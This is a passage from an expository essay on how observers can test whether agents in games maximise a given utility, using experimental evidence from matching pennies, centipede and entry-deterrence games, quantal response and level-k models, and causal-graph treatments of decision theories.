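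So we can't say how Row responds to its payoff until we specify what happens to Column. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) defines a payoff intervention as changing a player's payoffs and then solving for the equilibrium again. By that definition, raising $x$ has no effect on Row's play in the Nash equilibrium. The paper treats setting another player's action directly as a separate intervention.

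The effect of the change also depends on who learns of it before choosing a policy, as in the job market example of Hammond and colleagues. If both players learn that $x$ has gone from 80 to 320, Row's play stays the same and Column's changes. If only Row learns of it, Column keeps playing Left half the time, so Row should switch to Top. If only Column learns of it, neither has a reason to change, because Row still plays Top half the time, which leaves Column indifferent.

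### What people did

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, ran this experiment with $x$ at 80, 320 and 44. Their subjects were economics students at the University of Virginia, who played for real money. Fifty of them, in randomly matched pairs, played each version once, with other games in between. In the table, the regrets are the average number of cents that players lost by not best-responding to the observed behaviour of the other side. (They are calculated from the published frequencies and are not in the paper.)

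| $x$ | Top: equilibrium / observed | Left: equilibrium / observed | Row's regret | Column's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% / 48% | 50% / 48% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 320 | 50% / 96% | 12.5% / 16% | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| 44 | 50% / 8% | 91% / 80% | 0.4 | 6.7 |

Row players responded very strongly to their own payoff, though in equilibrium it shouldn't affect their choices. Allowing for risk aversion doesn't change the prediction for Row. Column only ever gets 40 or 80, so Row has to play Top half the time to make Column indifferent, whatever Column's attitude to risk. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the result either. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Jack Ochs on a similar game, in which Row players still chose Top considerably more than half the time after as many as 50 rounds.

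The regrets are more surprising than the frequencies, because Column players lost more money through their choices than Row players did, even though they played roughly as the equilibrium predicts. At $x = 320$, 96% of Rows played Top, so every Column should have played Right, and the 16% who played Left each gave up about 37 cents in expectation. Rows were far from the equilibrium but lost almost nothing, because with 16% of Columns playing Left, Top was worth 84.8 cents to Row and Bottom only 73.6.

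That last comparison is fragile. There were only 25 Columns, and 4 of them played Left. If only 3 had, Bottom would have been the better choice by 1.6 cents. And if Row's utility were the square root of money rather than money itself, Bottom would have been slightly better even with 4 playing Left.

Row's low regret is also weak evidence that Row was optimising, because Column's behaviour was close to the mix that makes Row indifferent. A Row who always chose Bottom at $x = 320$ would have lost only 11 cents. The share of Rows playing Top went from 8% to 48% to 96% as $x$ rose, which is better evidence that they wanted money.

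### Quantal response equilibrium

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, explains this pattern by letting players make mistakes. The model adds a random error to the expected utility of each action, and the player chooses the action with the highest total. In equilibrium, players' expected utilities are based on correct beliefs about how often the others choose each action, including by mistake. The errors may represent miscalculation, or things that matter to the players but aren't in the model.

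The usual version applies the logit rule from the noisy mouse to both players at once:

$$t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(xl - 40)}}, \qquad l = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(40 - 80t)}}.$$

Each equation contains the unknown from the other, so they have to hold together. With $\beta = 0.05$ and payoffs in cents, the solution at $x = 80$ is one half for both. At $x = 320$ Row plays Top 82% of the time and Column plays Left 22% of the time. At $x = 44$ the figures are 36% and 64%. (These solutions are worked out here for Goeree and Holt's game.)

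The response to one's own payoff doesn't depend on the logit formula. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) prove this for a game of this form. They assume only that a player chooses an action more often when its expected utility rises, that better actions are more likely than worse ones, and that choice probabilities are never zero and vary smoothly. To see why, suppose $x$ rises and Row doesn't play Top more often. Then Column has no reason to play Left less often, so $xl$ rises and Top becomes more attractive to Row. Row therefore plays Top more often, which contradicts the supposition.

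An observer who expects some noise should therefore expect Row to respond to its own payoff even when Column can adapt, because Row shows no response only if it plays exactly the Nash equilibrium.

The simple logit version correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. If both players have the same $\beta$ and want only money, no value of $\beta$ makes Row play Top more than about 85% of the time at $x = 320$, or less than about 35% of the time at $x = 44$. At the 85% limit, the probability that 24 or more of 25 players choose Top is about 9%, so the result at $x = 320$ isn't a serious problem for the model. The result at $x = 44$ is a serious problem, because the probability that 2 or fewer choose Top at the 35% limit is only about 1 in 400.

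One possible repair is to change the utility. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) add risk aversion to quantal response and find that it explains behaviour in several such games very well, with similar estimates of risk aversion across them. Another repair is to stop assuming that players have correct beliefs, since that assumption is hard to justify in a game they play only once. Goeree and Holt lean towards explaining behaviour by players' noisy guesses about what others will do.

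### Can quantal response be wrong?

A model with adjustable errors may fit the data simply because it could fit any data. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) proves that for any game and any choice frequencies strictly between 0 and 1, some distribution of errors makes those frequencies a quantal response equilibrium. This remains true if the errors must average zero and either be independent across actions or follow the same distribution for every action. It fails only if the errors must be both independent and identically distributed, as in the logit version.

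Goeree and colleagues give an example of how this works. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another is worth 2, and we want an agent that chooses the worse one 90% of the time. The better option gets no error, and the worse option gets an error of 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. This error averages zero, but nine times out of ten it makes the worse option appear to be worth 3, so the agent chooses it.

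This is similar to the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise about planners and rewards, and it has the same consequence for inferring a utility. As Haile and colleagues point out, if any behaviour fits any payoffs, then an observer learns nothing new about payoffs from behaviour in a single game, and repeating the game many times doesn't help.

Comparing different games helps, provided the errors don't change arbitrarily between them. Haile and colleagues suggest assuming invariance, meaning that a player's errors have the same distribution in every game. When payoffs change, one can then rank the player's actions by how much each gained in expected utility relative to the others. The player must choose the top-ranked action at least as often as before, and the same holds for the top two combined, the top three, and so on. The observer calculates expected utilities from the opponents' observed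 behaviour, so doesn't have to predict how the opponents will adapt.

Goeree and Holt's data pass this test. As $x$ rose from 44 to 80 to 320, Row's advantage from Top, given how Columns actually played, was −4.8, −1.6 and 11.2 cents, and the share playing Top rose each time. Column's advantage from Left was 33.6, 1.6 and −36.8 cents, and the share playing Left fell each time. Neither paper includes this check. However, a Row who played Top half the time in every version would also have passed, because the test only requires that the probability not fall.

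Invariance may also be false. People might make larger errors when the stakes are larger, and Haile and colleagues note that researchers often estimate a new $\beta$ for each set of payoffs. They therefore also consider the weaker assumption that changing only the opponent's payoffs doesn't affect a player's errors. Another of their tests removes some of a player's options, which should never make the player less likely to choose any that remain. The opponent might react to the removal, so they suggest using an opponent whose payoff doesn't depend on what the player does, which is in effect another way to hold the opponent's behaviour fixed.

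The conditions of Goeree and colleagues can rule out some choice frequencies even within one game. At $x = 320$, they require Row to play Top at least half the time and Column to play Left between 12.5% and 50% of the time. The observed frequencies, 96% Top and 16% Left, meet both requirements, but a pair of frequencies picked at random would do so 19% of the time.

### A test with 200 games per person

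Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, ran a much larger test across games. Each of their 100 participants at the University of Vienna played 200 rounds of matching pennies against changing partners. The game had the same structure as Goeree and Holt's, but the experimenters varied one payoff for each player from round to round.

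In Nash equilibrium, players respond to the other player's payoff but not to their own. Participants responded to both, and about equally. In a logit regression for players in Row's role, the coefficients were 0.027 for their own payoff and 0.028 for the other player's.

Hoelzemann and colleagues then tested whether each participant behaved as a quantal responder. Under the conventional assumptions, which include risk neutrality and logit errors, they rejected this for 70% of participants. When they instead estimated the utility and the error distribution from the data, they rejected it for 30%. The more flexible version was still testable because it assumed that neither changed from game to game.

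Small and very large estimated errors were more common than the logit formula implies, and medium-sized ones were less common. The errors also didn't average zero, because participants tended to choose whichever action appeared at the top of the screen. An observer who always displayed the same action at the top could mistake this habit for a preference for that action.

Their simulations show that assuming the wrong utility can lead an analyst to infer irrationality wrongly. They generated 2,000 rounds of play by agents who followed quantal response exactly and had a curved utility of money, then analysed the play as if utility were linear. A test that should have rejected quantal response only 5% of the time did so at least 94% of the time.

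Melo and colleagues, in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016), describe their test as a joint test of quantal response, risk neutrality, unchanging errors, and a single equilibrium in the data. In a larger version of matching pennies, they rejected this joint hypothesis for the pooled data but failed to reject it for more than half of the individual participants.

### Predicting other people's mistakes

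Quantal response allows for noisy choices but assumes correct beliefs. Level-$k$ reasoning instead allows for incorrect beliefs. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player best-responds to level-1 players, and so on. Everyone above level 0 optimises without noise, but each assumes that the others reason one step less.

The standard illustration is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) studied it experimentally. As ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* explains, nobody should pick a number above 66, because two-thirds of the average can't exceed about 66.7. But if nobody does, nobody should pick a number above about 44, and so on down to 0, which is the equilibrium. A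 level-1 player expects an average of 50 and picks 33, while a level-2 player expects an average of 33 and picks 22.

Suppose you play against nine people, of whom three pick 50, three pick 33 and three pick 22. If you pick 0, the equilibrium choice, the average is 31.5 and the target is two-thirds of that, 21, so the people who picked 22 win. If you pick 22.5, the average is 33.75, the target is 22.5, and you win outright. An observer who assumed that anyone trying to win would play the equilibrium would wrongly conclude that you weren't trying to win when you picked 22.5.

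Level-$k$ reasoning also fits Goeree and Holt's matching pennies data well. A level-1 Row thinks that Column is equally likely to play Left or Right, and so plays Top at $x = 320$ and Bottom at $x = 44$. A level-1 Column is indifferent because its payoffs are symmetric, so a level-2 Row plays the same as a level-1 Row. A level-2 Column anticipates the level-1 Row's choice and plays Right at $x = 320$ and Left at $x = 44$.

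If a third of players are level 1 and two-thirds are level 2, Rows should play Top 100% of the time at 320 and 0% at 44; the observed figures were 96% and 8%. Columns should play Left 17% of the time at 320 and 83% at 44; the observed figures were 16% and 80%. This calculation is not in the paper, and the shares were chosen after seeing the data, so the match is weak evidence. Including level-3 Rows would also worsen the fit, because they would anticipate level-2 Columns and play Bottom at 320.

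Level-1 reasoning alone can't explain the Vienna data, because a level-1 player ignores the other player's payoffs, whereas the participants responded to them about as much as to their own.

An experimenter can separate wrong beliefs from noisy choices by measuring the beliefs. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) recorded players' actions and asked what they expected their opponents to do, in a family of asymmetric games with varied payoffs. The experimenter can also tell players what their opponents do. If Column plays Left only 10% of the time at $x = 320$, Bottom is better for Row by 8 cents on average, so a level-1 Row who is told this and believes it should switch to Bottom.

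### When the best response is in no equilibrium

Goeree and Holt also ran a game based on one by the economist David Kreps. Payoffs are again in cents, with Row's first.

| | Left | Middle | Non-Nash | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 200, 50 | 0, 45 | 10, 30 | 20, −250 |
| Bottom | 0, −250 | 10, −100 | 30, 30 | 50, 40 |

The third column gets its name because Column does not play it in any Nash equilibrium. If Column played it, Row would play Bottom, and then Column would rather play Right. Yet about two-thirds of Column players chose the third column.

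Non-Nash was Column's best choice. Because 68% of Rows played Top, its expected payoff was 30 cents, compared with about −1 for Middle, −46 for Left and −157 for Right (calculated from the published table). Non-Nash is the best response whenever Row plays Top between about 4% and 89% of the time. Goeree and Holt suspected that people might be choosing it to avoid losses, so they added 300 cents to every payoff. The share choosing Non-Nash hardly changed, and it was still the best response to what Rows did.

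Another of their games shows how much equilibrium play can cost. Two players each claim an amount from 180 to 300 cents. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and if the claims differ, the higher claimant also pays $R$ cents to the lower one. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whether $R$ is large or small. Close to 80% of subjects claimed 180 when $R$ was 180, but roughly the same share claimed 300 when $R$ was 5.

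With $R = 5$, a player who made the equilibrium claim of 180 would have got at most 185 cents. A claim of 299 would have got 304 against anyone who claimed 300 and at least 175 against anyone else, which averages at least 278 if 80% claimed 300. The equilibrium claim would then have cost the player more than 90 cents on average. Such a player might well want money as much as anyone else, but overestimate how rational the other players are.

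To test whether a player in a simultaneous game maximises a given utility, an observer should compare the player's choice with the best response to what the others did, or to what the player had reason to expect them to do. A departure from the Nash equilibrium refutes only the stronger claim that every player is optimising and has correct beliefs about the others.

### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

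Sport lets us look for mixed equilibria outside the laboratory, because the players have opposed interests and we can usually assume they want to win. In a penalty kick, the kicker aims left or right and the goalkeeper dives left or right. If both play an equilibrium in which the kicker uses both sides, the kicker should score equally often on each. The same goes for how often a tennis player who serves to both sides of the box wins the point.

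Equal scoring rates on the left and right are mainly evidence about the goalkeeper, rather than about whether the kicker is optimising. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a kicker scores 95% of the time when the keeper dives away from the shot. When the keeper dives towards it, the kicker scores 50% of the time on the left and 70% on the right, with both players' directions given from the kicker's point of view. In equilibrium, the keeper dives left 36% of the time, and the kicker scores 79% of the time on either side.

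The kicker should aim left 36% of the time too. But a kicker who aims left 90% of the time still scores 79% on each side, as long as the keeper doesn't adjust. The mistake shows up in the keeper's results, because the keeper would concede about 55% of the time when diving left and 93% when diving right. So an observer should test the kicker by checking whether the keeper does equally well with both dives.

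A kicker also has to be unpredictable. Someone who alternates between left and right has an even record, but a keeper who notices the pattern can always dive the correct way. The observer therefore needs to look at the order of the kicks as well as the totals.

Sample size is a serious obstacle. Telling a 75% scoring rate from an 80% one takes about 1,090 kicks on each side, with the same error rates as in the experiments on noisy mice. Pooling kickers makes that number easier to reach but can hide the mistakes the test is meant to find. If one kicker scores 90% on the left and 70% on the right, and another does the reverse, the pooled rates for the two sides can be equal even though each kicker should aim at their better side more often.

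## Sequential games: threats, commitments and backward induction

A kicker and a goalkeeper act at the same time, so every kick shows what both of them do. When players move in turn, part of a player's decision rule may cover situations that never come up, and that part can still influence what the others do.

### A threat that nobody tests

Economists often use a game in which one firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it, which gives each firm 1, or start a price war, which gives each firm −1.

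"Stay out, fight" is a Nash equilibrium. Given the incumbent's plan to fight, entering would lower the entrant's payoff by 1, and if the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 whatever it planned to do. But the equilibrium isn't subgame perfect, because once the entrant is in, the incumbent does better by accommodating. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates.

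Now suppose the firms play "stay out, fight", and an observer wants to know whether the incumbent maximises profit. The observer sees only that nobody enters. If the entrant expects a fight with probability $f$, entering is worth $1 - 2f$ to it, so it stays out whenever $f$ is at least one half. If a firm did enter, the incumbent might always fight, might toss a coin to decide whether to fight, or might have been bluffing and not fight at all.

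The experimenter could force the entrant into the market for one year, after both firms have settled on their policies. The incumbent's decision to fight looks irrational in that year, because it gets −1 when it could have had 1, but the same rule earned it 2 in every other year. Suppose entrants know the incumbent's rule, and outside events force an entry in a fraction $e$ of years. Always fighting entry earns $2(1-e) - e = 2 - 3e$ per year on average, while always accommodating it earns 1. So fighting earns more if entry is forced in fewer than a third of years.

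Changing the payoffs a little doesn't help either. Let $a$ be the incumbent's profit from accommodating. If the experimenter announces that $a$ has gone from 1 to 1.2 or 0.8, "stay out, fight" remains an equilibrium and the incumbent can keep the same rule. A subgame perfect incumbent wouldn't respond to these changes either, since it accommodates whenever $a$ is above −1. So a lack of response doesn't show that the incumbent's utility is something other than profit.

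Larger changes in $a$ are more informative. An incumbent that decides only after entry will start fighting when $a$ falls below −1. An incumbent that chooses its rule in advance, knowing that entrants will learn it, gets 2 from the threat and $a$ from accommodating, so it will drop the threat when $a$ rises above 2. Both incumbents respond to profit, but they change their behaviour at very different values of $a$.

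The inference also depends on what each agent knows about the experiment. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends causal games to interventions that only some of the agents know about when they choose their policies. In the entry game, the experimenter could tell the incumbent in advance that the entrant will enter regardless. The threat then cannot deter anyone, so a profit-maximiser that is free to change its rule should accommodate. If it fights anyway, it may be bound by an earlier commitment, worried about entrants in other markets, or pursuing something other than profit. If it fights only when the entry comes as a surprise, it probably adopted the threat for the sake of profit.

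Whether a threat counts as empty can depend on how the observer represents the game. Hammond and colleagues show that a causal game often has more subgames than the game tree for the same situation, so subgame perfection rules out more threats in the causal game.

### Agents who gain only through their rule

The incumbent's action affects its own profit, at least once somebody has entered. Kenton and colleagues describe an agent that lacks even this influence. A red agent's choice affects a blue agent's utility but not its own, while the blue agent's choice affects the red agent's utility. (Blue's choice must also affect its own utility, or Blue would have no reason to respond to Red.)

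In an invented example, a restaurant cook gets a bonus of 1 for every fish dish that diners order. He can use fresh or frozen fish and earns the same whichever he uses. Fresh fish is worth 2 to a diner, frozen fish −1 and soup 0. Diners order without seeing the fish, so the cook's bonus for the night is already settled when he chooses which fish to use. But diners hear about the cook's rule over time, and they order fish if his rule is to use fresh fish and soup if it is to use frozen.

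The procedure for discovering agents holds the diners' decision rule fixed while it varies the bonus. With the diners' rule fixed, the cook gains nothing from either kind of fish, so if he breaks ties in a fixed order he never changes his own rule. The procedure finds no terminal edge and labels both his choice and his bonus as chance nodes. The proof that it labels nodes correctly doesn't apply here, because it assumes that agents can affect their own utilities through their actions.

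Kenton and colleagues think that the mechanised graph is still right in such a case and that the error comes from converting it into a game graph. The mechanised graph contains a path from the cook's rule to the diners' rule, then through the order to the bonus. However, their assumptions exclude agents who exploit such a path, and the researchers leave open which agents learn to do so.

An experimenter could look for these agents by letting the diners adapt. Suppose the restaurant replaces the bonus with a fine of 1 for every fish dish. A cook who used fresh fish to attract orders should now switch to frozen fish to put people off. If he switches when the diners can respond, but not when he knows that their orders are fixed, he was probably choosing the fish to influence their expectations. A thorough experimenter would test players under both conditions, because the cook's interest in his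 bonus is invisible when the diners can't adapt, while Row's interest in money in matching pennies was invisible when Column could.

### Choosing acts or choosing rules

Whether an agent exploits this path depends on what it thinks it is choosing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the graphs to compare several answers. One example is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that contains 1,000 dollars. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put a million dollars in the opaque box if they predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. In the mechanised graph, the prediction depends on your decision rule $\tilde D$, but not on your decision $D$.

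Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best effects, given what you have observed. It calculates

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(D = d), \mathrm{Obs}].$$

Setting $D$ by intervention cuts its link to your decision rule, so your action gives you no evidence about the prediction, and you take both boxes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces $\mathrm{do}(D = d)$ with $D = d$, which makes your action evidence about the prediction. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so you take one box.

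Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), intervenes on something else: the function that produces the decision. MacDermott and colleagues write this as

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde D = \tilde d)].$$

They argue that FDT differs from CDT in two ways. It is "updateless", meaning it picks a decision rule without conditioning on what the agent has observed. It also uses a logical notion of causation, in which changing your rule changes the rule of anyone running the same source code.

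These differences can occur separately, which makes six theories. The table shows what they recommend in Newcomb's problem and two variants. In the transparent version, you can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the second box only if they predict that you would take it alone if you saw it full. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you and an exact copy of you each choose whether to cooperate. Defecting is better for you whatever the copy does, but you both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The last column, which isn't in the paper, applies the theories to an incumbent that sees an entrant come in. It assumes that entrants can usually tell the incumbent's rule.

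| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Entry game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate | Accommodate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect | Accommodate |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate | Accommodate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Fight |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect | Fight |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Fight |

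The entry game resembles the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with the entrant as the predictor. An agent that takes both boxes when it sees the million will rarely see it, and averages about 11,000 dollars. An agent that follows the policy it would have liked to commit to beforehand averages 990,010 dollars. Similarly, an incumbent that would accommodate an entrant will usually face one.

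Suppose entrants correctly predict the incumbent's rule with probability $c$, and enter if they expect it to accommodate. The incumbent then earns an average of $2c - (1-c) = 3c - 1$ with a rule of fighting, and $c + 2(1-c) = 2 - c$ with a rule of accommodating. Fighting is the better rule if $c$ is above 3/4.

If the incumbent takes the entry as given, accommodating is still best, even when it chooses a rule instead of an act. MacDermott and colleagues point out that acting as you would have committed yourself to act requires both choosing a rule and not conditioning on what you have seen.

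Kenton and colleagues assume that agents best-respond to the others' rules in every situation where they might have to decide. An updateless profit-maximiser breaks this assumption when it fights a surprise entry, even though it cares about profit as much as any other incumbent. Its act has a regret of 2, but the rule it follows may have none. An observer who reports only the act's regret assumes that acts should be judged rather than rules, which decision theorists still dispute.

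One can also measure the regret of a rule, at least when causation is ordinary. MacDermott and colleagues suggest assigning decision rules to agents at random. In the entry game, this would mean making some incumbents always fight and others always accommodate, letting entrants find out which rule each incumbent follows, and comparing profits. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to find out the effects of an intervention for the logical causation in FDT.

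### When any pattern of outcomes fits

So far the observer has known the players, the order of moves and the payoffs. Without this knowledge, the hypothesis that everyone reasons perfectly may not rule out any behaviour.

Backward induction is the usual way to solve games in which players move in turn and see every earlier move. One works out what the last player would choose, then what the second-to-last player would choose knowing this, and so on back to the start. *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable* (Bossert and Sprumont, 2013) studies what can be inferred by an observer who sees only which outcome a group reaches from each possible menu of outcomes. When an outcome is unavailable, all the branches that lead to it are removed from the game. The paper proves that whatever the group picks from each menu, some game explains all these choices by backward induction.

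Suppose a group picks 1 from {1, 2}, 2 from {2, 3}, 3 from {1, 3}, and 1 when all three are available. No single agent with a fixed ranking would do this, because the choices from the pairs form a cycle. But two players can produce these choices. Ann either ends the game at 1 or hands the move to Bob, who picks 2 or 3. Ann ranks the outcomes 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, and Bob prefers 2 to 3. When all three are available, Ann knows that Bob would pick 2, so she picks 1. When 2 is unavailable, Bob has to pick 3, so she hands him the move.

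Stranger patterns of choice need larger games. A group might pick 1 from {1, 2} and {1, 3}, 2 from {2, 3}, and 3 from {1, 2, 3}, even though it never picks 3 from a pair. Bossert and Sprumont give a game with five decision points that produces this pattern.

Their general proof counts exceptions, meaning menus where the choice departs from some fixed ranking. They first build a game for any pattern with one exception. For a pattern with more, they take two of the exceptions and "correct" one at a time, which gives two patterns with fewer exceptions each. By induction, there is already a game for each of these. They then add a new first player who chooses between the two games. On most menus the games lead to the same outcome, so this player has nothing to decide. On the two exceptional menus, one game gives the orderly choice and the other the odd one, and the new player prefers the odd one.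 (They check that a single ranking can do this for both menus.)

*Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Rehbeck, 2014) extends the result to players who can be indifferent, and *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Li and Tang, 2017) extends it to players with random preferences and so random choices.

The theorem relies on the freedom to invent players and branches, so an observer who knows the game can again refute backward induction. Suppose the observer knows that Ann moves first and can take 1 or pass, and that Bob chooses between 2 and 3 if she passes. If the outcome is 1 from {1, 2} and 2 from {2, 3}, then players who use backward induction and have fixed, strict preferences must reach 1 from {1, 2, 3}, because Bob would choose 2 and Ann prefers 1 to 2. The group that picks 3 from the full menu fails this test.

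Ray and Zhou (2001) worked out general conditions of this kind for a fixed game tree and a fixed assignment of moves to players. As Nishimura notes in a 2014 seminar paper, they assume that the observer sees the path the players take. Bossert and Sprumont mention a weaker restriction that Xu and Zhou studied, which lets each outcome appear only once in the tree and already excludes some patterns. An observer testing a particular utility can add its payoffs to the tree, and backward induction then often predicts a single path.

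### The centipede game

The best-known game in which people fail to follow that path is the centipede game. Two players take turns to stop the game or pass, and the money on the table grows with each pass. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, used these payoffs in dollars:

| If the game ends at | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 (first player stops) | 4 | 1 |
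| Move 2 (second player stops) | 2 | 8 |
| Move 3 (first player stops) | 16 | 4 |
| Move 4 (second player stops) | 8 | 32 |
| Move 5 (first player stops) | 64 | 16 |
| Move 6 (second player stops) | 32 | 128 |
| Move 6 (second player passes) | 256 | 64 |

At move 6, the second player gets 128 by stopping and 64 by passing, so they should stop. The first player should therefore stop at move 5 and take 64 instead of 32. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so the first player should stop immediately and take 4.

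McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, found that people rarely do this. Levitt and colleagues report that only about 5% of subjects in that study stopped at the first move. According to Caltech's magazine, only one of the 138 subjects stopped at every opportunity, and nine passed at the fourth and last move, when passing could only cost them money.

Some people may pass because they are altruistic and passing increases the total payoff, but this can't be the whole explanation. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey removed this motive in *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* by keeping the total the same throughout, and subjects still frequently failed to reach the equilibrium outcome.

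Perhaps people aren't good enough at reasoning backwards. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) tested this in *Field Centipedes* with highly ranked chess players. In the field experiment, 69% of the players stopped immediately, as did every Grandmaster (26, by Levitt and colleagues' count). In the laboratory, chess players who faced each other quickly converged to the equilibrium, while students who faced each other did not. When students faced chess players, the equilibrium outcome became ten times as common. The students' reasoning presumably hadn't improved that much, so their expectations of their opponents must have mattered.

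Levitt and colleagues tried to replicate the field experiment at two American chess tournaments in 2008, and got almost the opposite result. Players sat in separate rooms, didn't know who they were playing, and sent their moves by instant message. The first player stopped immediately in only 3.9% of 102 games, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first did so.

The same players also took a purer test of backward reasoning. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins 10 dollars. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. Since one player wins everything, neither generosity nor beliefs about the opponent should matter. In 57% of games, a player brought the total to 10 and then reached every later multiple of 10. When players could add up to 10, which makes the winning totals 1, 12, 23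 and so on, they solved only 13% of games at the first opportunity.

Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. In the centipede game, these players had ten chances to stop at the first move and passed every time. So at least for them, passing wasn't due to an inability to reason backwards.

Passing was also profitable. First players who passed at the first move made 44.85 dollars on average, when they could have had 4. In fact, a player who wants only money should pass unless the opponent is very likely to stop. At every move but the last, being stopped next halves what you could have taken, while another pass lets you take four times as much (or gives it to you, at the end). If the opponent stops with probability $s$, passing is better when

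$$\tfrac{1}{2}s + 4(1-s) > 1,$$

which means when $s$ is below 6/7, or about 86%. (This calculation uses the payoffs above and isn't in either paper.) Small doubts about the opponent's rationality, or a few opponents who pass by mistake as in quantal response, are therefore enough to make passing optimal.

Both groups of Grandmasters could therefore have been maximising money, with different expectations of their opponents. But this is easier to believe of those who passed. If second players in the field experiment had stopped 69% of the time, as first players did, then passing once and stopping at move 3 would have earned 6.34 dollars on average, compared with 4 for stopping immediately. If the Grandmasters who stopped were maximising money, they must have thought the second player was much more than 69% likely to stop.

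It is unclear why the two groups would have had such different expectations. Palacios-Huerta and Volij emphasise players' beliefs about how rational their opponents are. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, for instance by agreeing on draws or on how to split prize money. One Grandmaster told them that he would have stopped against an enemy but could trust a friend. Their participants also played several games with the same partner, unlike those in the original field experiment. That probably doesn't explain the difference, because only 1.9% stopped immediately when the centipede game came first.

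An observer who wants to know whether players maximise money should look at move 6, where beliefs don't matter. Passing there costs 64 dollars for certain, and 37% of the players who got that far passed. Two of them were among the fifteen perfect reasoners. This is much better evidence against pure money-maximising than any behaviour at move 1, although it comes from fewer people.

### Good play for a different utility

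If those players weren't maximising money, their choices may not have been mistakes. The same is true of rejected offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split 10 dollars and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders often reject low offers, and someone who turns down 2 dollars has a regret of 2 if money is their utility.

But suppose the responder also dislikes getting less than the other player, and subtracts half the difference from what they receive. An offer of 2 is then worth $2 - 0.5 \times 6 = -1$, so rejecting it is optimal. An offer of 3 is worth 1, and the responder accepts. (The numbers here and in the next two examples are invented.) The observer should test this utility on new choices, in case it merely fits the ones already seen. If the pot is 100 dollars, it implies that the responder will reject offers below 25.

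The responder could also be making a threat, like the incumbent. If proposers know that someone rejects anything below 4 dollars, they will offer 4. An experimenter can make the threat useless by rolling a die to set the offer and telling the responder so beforehand. A responder who wanted only to influence proposers will then accept 2 dollars, but one who dislikes getting less than the proposer will still refuse.

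In chess, a player with a completely won position may take thirty moves to deliver a checkmate that was available in five. An observer who thinks the player wants to win quickly will count 25 wasted moves. If the player wants only to win, every move that keeps the win certain is equally good, and the regret is zero. An observer can use the fifty-move rule to distinguish such a player from an incompetent one. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so a competent player who wants only to win will stop delaying as this limit approaches.

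AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose moves to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. Suppose it had to choose between a move that wins 90% of the time, usually by about ten points, and one that wins 97% of the time, usually by half a point. It would pick the second, which would look like a blunder to anyone who thought it was maximising its margin.

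A weak player trying to maximise points would also give some away, but in a different pattern. If AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, it should take risks when it is behind. It should prefer a 10% chance of winning by one point, with a loss by forty otherwise, to a certain loss by two. Maximising the probability of winning explains why a program would give up points both by playing safe when it is ahead and by gambling when it is behind.

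## How a false assumption of optimality corrupts causal conclusions

Analysts often can't run the experiments that would show whether an agent optimises a given utility. They may instead assume that it does, and infer from this what the agent values, which parts of a system are agents, or how people would react to a new rule. If the assumption is false, these conclusions can be badly wrong even when the model fits all past behaviour perfectly.

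### Values inferred from bids

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The seller can set a reserve price, the lowest bid they will accept, and would choose it better if they knew what the object was worth to the bidders. But they see only the bids, and a bidder who wants to make a profit bids less than their value. Economists can recover the values by assuming that the bidders are in equilibrium, which is an example of what they call structural estimation. (The auction below is invented, and its numbers follow from the definitions.)

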